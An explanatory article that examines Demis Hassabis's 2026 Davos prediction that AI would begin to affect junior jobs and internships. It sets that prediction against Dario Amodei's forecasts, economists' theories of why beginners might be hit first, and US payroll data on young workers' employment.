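# Demis Hassabis's 2026 prediction that AI would begin to affect junior jobs and internships

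## What did Hassabis predict at Davos?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind, later Google DeepMind, in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. On 20 January 2026, at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, he predicted that AI would begin to affect junior jobs and internships that year. He also advised students to become extremely good with AI tools, because that might do more for them than a traditional internship. He made the prediction in a few loosely worded sentences and hedged nearly all of them.

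Hassabis spoke in a half-hour session called "The Day After AGI" with Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated. She had interviewed the two men together in Paris a year earlier, and she opened by asking each whether he still stood by the AGI timeline he had given there.

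In January 2026, Hassabis was responsible for Google DeepMind's hiring. That August, he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, announced the move in staff notes that he and Hassabis published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

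The World Economic Forum published two versions of Hassabis's words. One is a speech-recognition transcript released with its podcast, Radio Davos. It contains some obvious errors (at one point Hassabis appears to speak of the "entry level child of jobs"). The other is *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026), an article for general readers with tidier quotes. The differences are small, but a few affect the meaning.

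### The exchange on jobs

Minton Beddoes recalled Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, then put the opposite case to Hassabis. She said US unemployment had risen slightly, but on her reading of the economic studies, this was because companies had hired too many people after the pandemic. She saw no "discernible impact" from AI on the labour market and said that, if anything, companies were hiring people to build it. She asked whether economists' usual answer would hold, that the amount of work is not fixed and new jobs replace old ones.

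In the near term, Hassabis expected AI to follow the usual pattern of a breakthrough technology, disrupting some jobs while new ones appear that are more valuable and perhaps more meaningful. He thought that "this year" people would see "the beginnings of maybe impacting the junior level", meaning entry-level jobs and internships. In the World Economic Forum article, the "maybe" comes earlier, so that people will "maybe see the beginnings of it". Both versions mean that the effect might not come, and that it would only be starting if it did.

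Hassabis's only evidence was an impression. He said there was "some evidence", which he and his colleagues could feel themselves, of "maybe like a slowdown in hiring". He was probably referring to Google DeepMind, but he gave no figures, departments or dates. His answer mildly contradicted the moderator, who had just said that nobody could see an effect.

The sentence that followed is missing from the Forum's article, and it changes the prediction a good deal. Hassabis said that the slowdown could be "more than compensated" by creative tools that nearly everyone can use, almost for free. For that reason he would tell a class of undergraduates to get "really unbelievably proficient" with them. His reasoning went through what AI developers call capability overhang, the gap between what existing models can do and what anyone has yet worked out how to do with them. The people who build the models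 are so busy building that they have little time to explore them. A student who does have the time can find uses that the builders have missed, and so become useful to an employer sooner. That could be "maybe better than a traditional internship", he said. (In the transcript students leapfrog into "a useful profession". In the article they become "useful in a profession", which is almost certainly what he meant.)

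Hassabis's forecast covered about the next five years. After AGI arrives, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". Earlier in the session he had stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. By that estimate, there is a roughly even chance that the period in which new jobs replace old ones will end within those five years. He added that too few professional economists were thinking about what happens then, and that a slightly slower pace of development might be a good thing.

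Later accounts dropped most of Hassabis's hedging. In the headline of The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026), both men expect the hit in 2026, with no "maybe". The World Economic Forum article introduced the quote as a warning about something "we're already seeing playing out". Hassabis claimed less than either article suggests, and a fair test of his prediction would use what he claimed.

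### Amodei's larger forecast

Amodei's forecast, from late May 2025, covers much the same jobs but includes figures. A week later Eadicicco and Stewart, writing for CNN, described it as a warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the forecast, this could happen within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Hassabis, at a festival in London that same week, told CNN that he was not too worried about a "jobpocalypse" and was more concerned about the technology falling into the wrong hands. His remark at Davos was therefore a small move towards Amodei's position.

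At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he now thought AI would take longer to affect jobs. He said he had "about the same view". He acknowledged that there had been no impact on the labour market when he first spoke, and said he had not claimed any. He now saw perhaps "a little beginnings of it" in software, and could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people at the junior level and later at the intermediate level.

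Amodei himself pointed out an apparent inconsistency in his timeline. He expects AI to be better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years, yet he allows up to five for half of junior office jobs to disappear. He explained that labour markets lag and adapt. About 80% of people once worked in farming, and when machines took over that work, people moved into factories and later into offices. Amodei accepts that this will happen again to some degree, but he worries that AI will improve so fast that it will "overwhelm our ability to adapt".

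Hassabis would not dispute much of that, and Amodei suggested that the two of them might be saying the same thing on different timescales. They differ on how soon AI can do most of the work of building its successor, which both men call closing the loop. Amodei thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because a machine can check the answers, but he expected the loop to close more slowly in fields where checking an answer requires a physical experiment. If Amodei is right, the early effects on junior jobs that Hassabis predicted would soon be followed by much larger effects, while the slower pace Hassabis expected would give beginners some years to adjust.

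Within a week of the session, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out what he called a battle plan against the risks of powerful AI. According to Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs as fast*, the essay repeats the figure of half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amodei said 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. That version omits "entry-level", which makes it a far bigger claim than the one he endorsed in the session with Hassabis.

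In June Amodei published a policy essay arguing that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly, according to the Chinese news story *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (凤凰网科技, 2026). He proposed wage insurance for people whom AI pushes into worse-paid work, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff, and a universal basic income if demand for human labour falls permanently. The story also reported that AI executives, including Amodei, had begun to talk less about unemployment and more about productivity. It cited Business Insider's explanation that their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

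In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", a line quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. That title overstates the finding. The CEO's forecast covered a range of one to five years from May 2025, so the finding counts against only the early end of that range, which had just passed.

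Two later versions are hard to compare with the original. In September, Anthropic described three scenarios for the US job market, and the headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) was the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. That would be more jobs than half of entry-level ones, unless entry-level positions make up over 40% of all white-collar work. It is also a scenario, which commits Anthropic to much less than a forecast would. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that AI could replace more and more entry-level office workers over the next five years. Taken literally, that warning moves the end date from 2030 to late 2031.

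### Executives who disagreed

Few of the business leaders Kahn met at Davos shared Amodei's view, and Kahn had his own reason to doubt it. Amodei had projected that AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. This seems to have come true at Anthropic, but at other software companies the share was between 25% and 40%. People who work at an AI lab may misjudge how fast others adopt the technology. The same doubt applies to Hassabis and the slowdown he felt at his own company.

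Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, raised the objection most relevant to juniors. He said Cognizant was hiring more entry-level graduates than ever, because they learn fast, often arrive with AI skills, and can be as productive as experienced staff when they use AI. Kahn replied that a growing number of studies in software, law and finance seemed to find instead that experienced professionals often get the most out of AI, since they can judge its output. Kumar did not really rebut this, and said companies also need experienced people to find the problems worth solving.

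The other examples are weaker evidence about beginners. Raj Sharma of the accounting firm EY said that AI agents had made it profitable to do tax work for mid-sized companies, a $6 billion market, "without firing a single employee". But a firm can keep all its employees and still hire fewer graduates. Executives at the software company Salesforce described retraining customer-support staff for new roles, and said that internal candidates had filled 50% of positions in the past year, compared with a historical average of 19%. That left a smaller share of openings for outside applicants.

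Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expected "a lot" of six-figure jobs in plumbing and construction because of the need to build data centres, according to a *Fortune* headline that ran beside Kahn's article on AGI. He may well be right, but someone hoping to become a junior analyst would have to train for a different trade to take one of those jobs. In October Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called it "a great time to go do the new thing", in remarks about young people entering work that Moore reported in *I think this is a great time* (2026). His encouragement leaves open how many junior jobs there will be.

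Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund, said at the meeting that AI "tends to eliminate entry-level functions". The World Economic Forum printed her quote alongside the one from Hassabis. Unlike him, she did not say "maybe".

Hassabis returned to the subject several times. In February he spoke of a "renaissance" that would follow a shakeout of 10 or 15 years, as Lichtenberg reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (2026). In May he told *Wired* that companies replacing engineers with AI showed "a lack of imagination". If engineers became three or four times as productive, he would rather have them do three or four times as much, according to PC Gamer's *If engineers are becoming three or four times more productive*. This argument against firing engineers need not conflict with what he said in January about hiring juniors,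 although one might expect a company with that much extra work to want juniors.

Hassabis gave his fullest later answer in a talk at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published on 18 June. Asked what students should do, he repeated his Davos advice to embrace the tools, because even the labs have only begun to explore what they can do. He added that students drawn to science, mathematics and computing should still study those subjects, since people who understand how the tools work will use them better. He thought that would hold for at least ten years. He also expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year, so his career advice now extended well into what he had called uncharted territory.

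At Stanford, Hassabis also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their statements, and wondered whether raising money had something to do with it. That is a reasonable suspicion about AI executives, including Hassabis, who was advising students to master the kind of products his company makes.

### The parts that can be tested

Checking the prediction requires defining three terms. An entry-level or junior job is one meant for someone with little or no experience in the occupation. Researchers can seldom observe this directly, so they use proxies such as the worker's age, the job title or the time since graduation. All of these misclassify some people. For example, a study based on age may count an experienced 24-year-old who started work at 17 as a beginner, and it will miss a 40-year-old who is retraining as a programmer.

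An internship is a temporary placement, usually for a student, that gives work experience and often serves as a long trial for a permanent job. Because internships end on a set date, a decline would appear mostly as fewer places or fewer interns getting jobs afterwards, rather than as layoffs.

An occupation is AI-exposed if current AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Researchers typically score an occupation by listing its tasks and judging how much AI could help with each. Programming, for example, scores high, and plumbing scores low. The score does not measure whether anyone in the occupation uses AI. A high score also does not mean that the jobs will disappear, because tasks that AI only speeds up can also raise the score.

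With those terms in place, the prediction comes apart into six claims.

| Part | What Hassabis said | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "This year", meaning 2026 | No sign of an effect by the end of 2026 |
| Size | "The beginnings" | No change at all, or a collapse |
| Who | Junior and entry-level workers, interns | Experienced workers in the same occupations do just as badly |
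| Channel | "A slowdown in hiring" | Junior jobs disappear mainly through layoffs |
| Cause | AI | Junior jobs fall just as much in occupations with little AI exposure |
| Offset | Tools could "more than" make up for the loss | Beginners who are good with AI still end up worse off than earlier beginners did |

Some parts of the prediction are much easier to fail than others. Hassabis predicted only "the beginnings" of an effect, which almost any small decline would satisfy, so he deserves little credit for that part alone. The timing is also hard to judge. If he could already feel a slowdown in January 2026, it must have started before the year he named. Data showing an earlier start would make his prediction late rather than wrong.

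The real disagreement is about cause, because Minton Beddoes had already offered another explanation in her question. Companies that hired too many people after the pandemic would also slow their hiring, and they might well start with juniors. A drop in junior jobs could then match the prediction's timing, size, affected group and channel even if AI had little to do with it.

The offset is the boldest of the six, and Hassabis left it unclear whose loss the tools would make up for. He may have meant that an individual student who learns the tools can still get hired. That can be true while the number of openings shrinks, but then each student who gets ahead this way takes a place that another would have had. For the tools to make up the loss to beginners as a group, they would have to create new work, either because employers find new uses for juniors who are good with AI or because young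 people start their own businesses. At Stanford he guessed that there might be more small, entrepreneurial ventures and fewer big companies, but added, "I don't know."

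## Why would AI reach junior workers first?

Junior hiring can fall for many reasons, so a fall supports Hassabis's prediction only if AI gives employers a reason to do without beginners first. Hassabis offered no such reason at Davos, but economists have proposed several. Their explanations differ on which beginners would lose out and whether the result would be fewer jobs or lower pay.

### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

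The most common explanation starts from the knowledge a new graduate can offer an employer. Codified knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language or the standard clauses of a lease, has been written down, and people can learn it from texts and procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from working beside people who already have it, who often cannot explain it. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, uses investment banking as an example in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). Filling in a financial model is largely a standard procedure, but it takes judgement to know which model suits the deal or to notice an anomaly that the procedure would miss.

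Language models learn from text, so they tend to be strongest in subjects people have written the most about. Formal education teaches much of the same material. A new graduate therefore arrives with knowledge that AI can easily supply, while a colleague with 15 years' experience also has knowledge that isn't in textbooks. That colleague may even benefit from AI, because someone has to judge what it produces. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest this difference in knowledge as one possible reason for the weak employment of young workers that they found in US payroll records.

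Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, made a similar argument in career advice quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026). His example is a factory's head of engineering, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, then negotiates the plan with workers and management. AI "commoditizes codified knowledge", he wrote, but much of the value of a messy job comes from local knowledge. He advised people to take the messy job. Beginners may find this advice hard to follow, since few factories would hire them as head of engineering.

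Older software could only follow rules that a programmer had spelled out, so most tacit skills were out of its reach. David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that modern AI learns from examples, and so can acquire skills that nobody has put into words. If they are right, tacit knowledge protects experienced staff only where their work leaves few records for a model to learn from. Negotiations on a factory floor probably leave very few, while a senior programmer may have many years of stored corrections to other people's code.

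If this explanation is right, young people's employment should fall most in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers should do best where tacit knowledge matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report suggestive evidence of both. A harder test would be to track experienced workers in occupations that leave rich digital records. If their employment starts to fall too, tacit knowledge protected them only temporarily.

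### Work that is easy to check

At the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said that work is easier to automate when it can be checked. He was comparing fields of work, but his point could also apply to junior jobs.

When output is easy to check, it is easier both to train AI on a task and to use AI for it at work. During training, developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass a test, without paying a person to grade each one. Later, an employer can more safely give AI a task if someone will quickly spot a bad result. Junior work often meets this condition because firms designed it for human beginners. Few firms would let a new analyst send a client a spreadsheet that no one else had read, so they give beginners tasks that a senior can check in much less time than it would take to do them. If AI takes over the task, the senior can go on checking as before.

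But plenty of junior work is hard to check. A laboratory assistant may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment worked. The tests that catch a junior programmer's mistakes also catch a senior programmer's. If ease of checking determines which jobs AI affects first, losses should depend more on the task than on seniority. Junior jobs should shrink first where the work can be checked quickly and hold up where it can't, and senior staff who do mostly testable work should eventually lose ground too. Researchers could test this by sorting occupations by how long their output takes to verify, which the usual AI exposure scores do not measure.

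### Fewer hours of work, then fewer hires

The same AI tool can affect junior and senior workers very differently. In a hypothetical firm, four juniors and four seniors each work 40 hours a week, and AI halves the time that routine tasks take. Those tasks fill 96 of the juniors' 160 weekly hours, but only 32 of the seniors'.

| | Four juniors | Four seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week before AI | 160 | 160 |
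| Routine hours before AI | 96 | 32 |
| Routine hours with AI | 48 | 16 |
| Total hours for the same output | 112 | 144 |
| Full-time workers needed | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Rise in demand that would keep all four employed | about 43% | about 11% |

Now suppose demand for the firm's output rises by 20%. The firm then needs about 3.4 juniors and 4.3 seniors, which is fewer juniors and more seniors than it had before, even though everyone has the same tool.

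Whether demand could rise by 43% depends on what the firm sells. If the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers, the price of junior work falls by 30%, and customers can buy 43% more of it for what they paid before. So junior employment holds up only if customers keep spending as much in total. That is easy to imagine for software, since most companies have a long list of programs they want, but harder for annual tax returns, because each client needs only one.

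The firm can go from four juniors to about three without dismissing anyone, by leaving a post empty when one of them leaves or is promoted. That avoids severance pay and bad feeling, and is easy to reverse if the AI works less well than expected. Little changes for the three who remain, but a student who graduates that summer finds one fewer opening. New graduates need someone to hire them straight away, while an experienced worker can go for years without needing a new job.

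This mechanism would reduce hiring without raising separations (dismissals, layoffs and resignations), which is the pattern in the payroll data. But the pattern would be the same whatever caused employers to slow hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that a general slowdown could hit young workers in AI-exposed jobs especially hard, because those jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. The drop in junior hiring is therefore as consistent with Minton Beddoes's explanation as with AI.

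The drop in hiring may also be temporary. Ide cites a 2026 model by Friebel and colleagues in which AI changes the number of juniors a firm wants for each senior. As firms adjust, they freeze hiring at first, and hiring then fluctuates before it settles. If the model is right, some of the lost hiring would come back.

### Who pays for training

Junior employees' routine work helps pay for their training. The economist Gary Becker argued that a firm has little reason to teach skills that are useful anywhere, because a rival can hire the worker away afterwards. Garicano describes the usual solution in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The associate accepts lower pay in return for learning the trade, and the firm recovers its costs before the associate leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm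 loses that income and again has little reason to train associates.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain mathematically. Luis Rayo, of the Kellogg School of Management, explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) that the model assumes the junior cannot afford to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later. The senior therefore stretches out the training and gets cheap labour in return until it ends.

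AI changes the bargain in two ways, which Rayo calls raising the floor and raising the ceiling. The floor is the level of knowledge below which AI does the work almost for free. As the floor rises, juniors start on more advanced tasks but have less left to learn. The senior then has less knowledge to trade for their labour, so the training ends sooner. The ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. As the ceiling rises, juniors have more to learn, and training them becomes more profitable.

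The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. In an invented example, the novice produces $100 of work an hour, so the graduate must produce at least $272 for the guarantee to hold. If better AI raises the novice's figure to $150 and the graduate's only to $300, the ratio falls to 2 and training is no longer guaranteed to be as profitable. Training then gets shorter but does not necessarily collapse, though further advances in AI put the whole career path at risk.

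The wider damage would come later. A firm that stops training juniors saves money this year, and for a while it can hire experienced people from its competitors. If those competitors also stop training juniors, they will all run short of trained mid-career staff. Rayo's worst case is that "we start losing knowledge" as a society.

In Ide's model, the next generation ends up less skilled even though every beginner finds a job. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices all start out the same and have no money, while experts differ in skill. Each expert runs a project made up of routine tasks. Machines do some of them and novices do the rest, and each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Every novice would like to learn from the best experts, but novices cannot pay for a place and wages cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have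 more applicants than places.

The economy grows because the best experts each train more than one novice, so their skill spreads. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^*θ*. *N* is the amount of routine work in a project and *I* is the part that machines do, so *N* − *I* is the number of novices per expert. The exponent *θ* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when outstanding experts are more common. More automation means fewer novices per expert, which slows growth.

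Ide illustrates this with an example in which new machines reduce the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. The example's values, which Ide did not estimate from data, imply that output jumps by about 68% at once, but its growth drops from about 30% to about 10% per period. By the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. Nobody in the example is unemployed. The novices whom the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to pass on.

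Ide describes several cases in which technology does not harm novices' training. If machines save experts enough supervision time, the experts can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does not harm training, and technology that creates new work for novices speeds up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of juniors better than it fits these cases.

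The assumption that beginners learn from the people around them has decent support. Ide cites a 2026 study of a Fortune 500 firm by Emanuel and colleagues, in which younger engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. There is much less evidence that AI is sending graduates to weaker mentors. Ide cites only press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

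If Garicano and Rayo are right, training should shrink first in businesses that sell junior workers' time, such as law and consulting. To test Ide's model, researchers would have to follow graduates to their first employers, because the number of junior jobs might not change. The shortage of expertise that both models predict could not show up in 2026 data, since that year's beginners would not yet be experienced workers.

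Autor and Thompson accept that firms cannot all rely on other firms to train people, but expect new arrangements to fill the gap if the problem spreads. They mention medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators as existing ways for novices to gain experience outside an ordinary job. New arrangements like these would need funding and would come too late for a student who could not find a first job in 2026.

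### Reasons to expect beginners to gain

The best-known early study of AI at work suggested that AI could benefit junior workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies in real time. Ide reports that agents resolved 15% more problems with its help and that the less experienced ones gained most. According to Autor and Thompson, the tool helped junior agents master the job faster. If beginners become competent sooner, an employer might reasonably hire more of them.

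The firm might also hire fewer workers. If agents resolve 15% more problems an hour and the number of calls stays the same, it needs about 13% fewer hours of work. An assistant that suggests replies may also be a step towards one that sends them. Autor and Thompson compare this with chess, where teams of a human and a computer could briefly beat either one alone, until human help no longer improved the computer's play. They suspect customer service may be going the same way.

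Later studies of programmers do not show the same advantage for beginners. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Fawzy and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to check and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. However, in a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of the time.

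He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting). After adopting AI, developers in the lowest engineering tier produced about 27% more pull requests, compared with 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff engineers above them. These differences were not statistically significant, so the data do not clearly show that AI increased code output more for either beginners or experienced engineers at this company.

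Autor and Thompson raise a different objection. They think the effect depends on which of an occupation's tasks AI removes. If it removes the tasks that need the least expertise, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If it removes the tasks that need the most expertise, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

*Expertise* (2025) tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. It estimated how much expertise a task needs from how specialised the words in its description are. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost mainly simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping, and their wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. The inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and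 stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%.

Writing basic code is a minor chore for a senior software engineer, but it is the main thing a junior has to offer. AI that writes basic code should therefore raise senior engineers' pay and lower entry-level pay. Autor and Thompson argue that it could also increase the number of junior jobs by letting in people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. More junior jobs would be nearly the opposite of what Hassabis predicted.

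Garicano would probably doubt that such people could do the job. In Silicon Continent he describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill people need to direct AI rather than compete with it. Someone who can't spot a subtle security flaw in AI-generated code is below that threshold, even if they have a clear idea of the product. Much therefore depends on how much technical skill a person needs to supervise AI, which will change as the models improve.

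In Autor and Thompson's framework, an occupation that loses tasks also has less work to do, which reduces employment. Junior programming could thus become open to more people while offering less work, so the effect on the number of jobs is uncertain. Both changes would lower pay, which makes pay the clearer test. In the payroll data so far, the adjustment has come through employment rather than base pay, which counts against their account, at least in the short run. But their evidence covers almost four decades, and pay may take longer to adjust.

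### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

AI output needs checking, which could use up the 16 hours a week that the invented firm's four seniors saved between them. If each now spends four more hours a week checking, the firm needs all four again. Another junior who uses AI to produce more work would only add to what needs checking, so the firm would do better to hire someone who can check it.

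At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The researchers conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write.

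The company got around much of this bottleneck by having AI review more of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The company did not have to undo changes more often as a result, although that measure would miss many problems that take longer to appear. The company was also close to an ideal case, with no limits on spending for AI tools, so other employers may find the bottleneck harder to avoid.

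AI that reviews code well enough could help or hurt juniors. It would reduce the advantage that a shortage of human reviewers gives experienced applicants, but it would also remove some teaching, because programmers learn from each other partly through reviewers' comments. He and colleagues did not study hiring, and they give one set of figures for all reviewers, so their data cannot show whether the extra checking fell on senior staff. Job advertisements might show this. If checking is what holds firms back, the share of openings that ask for experience should rise most in work that a human has to sign off, such as auditing, and least where firms are free to let software approve the result.

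## How far have junior jobs fallen?

In a large sample of US firms, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. The number in less exposed occupations rose by about 10%. Yet unemployment among recent US college graduates in the summer of 2026 was no higher than in some earlier summers. These findings can both be right, because the employment figures come from counting jobs at particular firms and the unemployment figures come from asking people whether they have work.

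### The payroll records

The job count comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States, about one worker in six. The records show who holds a job each month, and there are enough of them to study a single age group within one occupation.

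The researchers followed a panel of firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The panel covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees under 70 each month. Keeping the same firms prevents employment from appearing to rise whenever ADP gains a client. But the panel misses junior jobs at newer firms and includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. The results were similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the panel, but ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm either way.

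The study ranks occupations by exposure using scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged the scores for each occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups, or exposure quintiles.

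The quintiles hold similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of people. In a closely related ADP sample, the most exposed quintile had 38.3% of the workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. The most exposed occupations therefore make up a large part of office work, including software development and customer service.

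### Where the 19% comes from

The study's headline figure, a 19% shortfall, is easy to misread. It is easier to understand if we start with 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, divided between the quintiles in the same proportions as in the panel.

| | Two most exposed quintiles | Other three quintiles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in November 2022 | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Change by June 2026 | about −11% | about +10% | about −2% |
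| Workers in June 2026 | about 51 | about 47 | about 98 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had about 63 of these workers instead of 51. Employment was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of this 12-worker gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that happened elsewhere but might not have happened in the exposed occupations.

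Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the panel fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of junior jobs have disappeared. Young workers still did poorly compared with older ones, since employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among workers aged 35 to 40.

Employment among experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles, the same as for young people in less exposed work. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed quintile and about 6% in the whole panel. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the panel, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of job loss across the economy.

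At firms with records back to 2018, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. For workers aged 26 to 30, the difference was about five points, which could be chance, and for older workers it was close to zero.

The headline figures in successive versions of the study are 13%, 16% and 19%, but the first two measure something different from the third. They came from a statistical model that compares occupations within the same firm, after removing the effects of anything that changed employment across the whole firm in a given month, such as the loss of a big contract. The estimated relative decline was 13% using data to July 2025 and 16% using data to September 2025.

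The 19% is the simple ratio above, without that adjustment. The same ratio showed a 15% shortfall in the July 2025 data, so the shortfall grew by four points, not six, in eleven months. The researchers now prefer the ratio because it requires no modelling choices. The within-firm estimates have also become less dependable. They changed more than the ratio did when the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations. The new estimates still point to a decline for young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision depends on which firms the sample includes.

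### The pace of the decline

Most of the shortfall already existed when Hassabis spoke in January 2026. It took 32 months to reach 15% and another 11 to reach 19%, which is about the same pace or slightly slower. Fortune (2026) reported that the decline in early-career employment in highly exposed occupations had worsened, from 2.8% in the period to April 2024 to more than 4% a year after that. The shortfall could still have grown no faster than before if growth in less exposed jobs was weakening too.

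The latest figures suggest it was, at least in the jobs least exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard of monthly ADP figures, last updated on 21 October 2026, breaks down early-career employment by sex.

| Yearly change in employment, ages 22 to 25 | Since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
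| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen faster over the past year for both women and men. But among women, employment has also started to fall in the least exposed jobs, so the difference between the two quintiles was only 1.8 points in the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since 2022. This narrowing may not last, because the least exposed quintile is small and its figures could be erratic.

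Women are also more likely to hold exposed jobs. In the dashboard's sample, 43.8% of women work in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32.4% of men.

The decline also varies by place and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. On the dashboard, employment has fallen sharply among young software developers and customer service representatives but grown among their older colleagues. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed, and among home health aides the youngest workers have gained the most.

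### Fewer hires, similar pay

In the ADP panel, hiring and separations have both slowed since 2022 for all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so departures cannot explain the gap. But hiring rates for exposed and less exposed young workers diverged after 2022, which matches the "slowdown in hiring" that Hassabis described.

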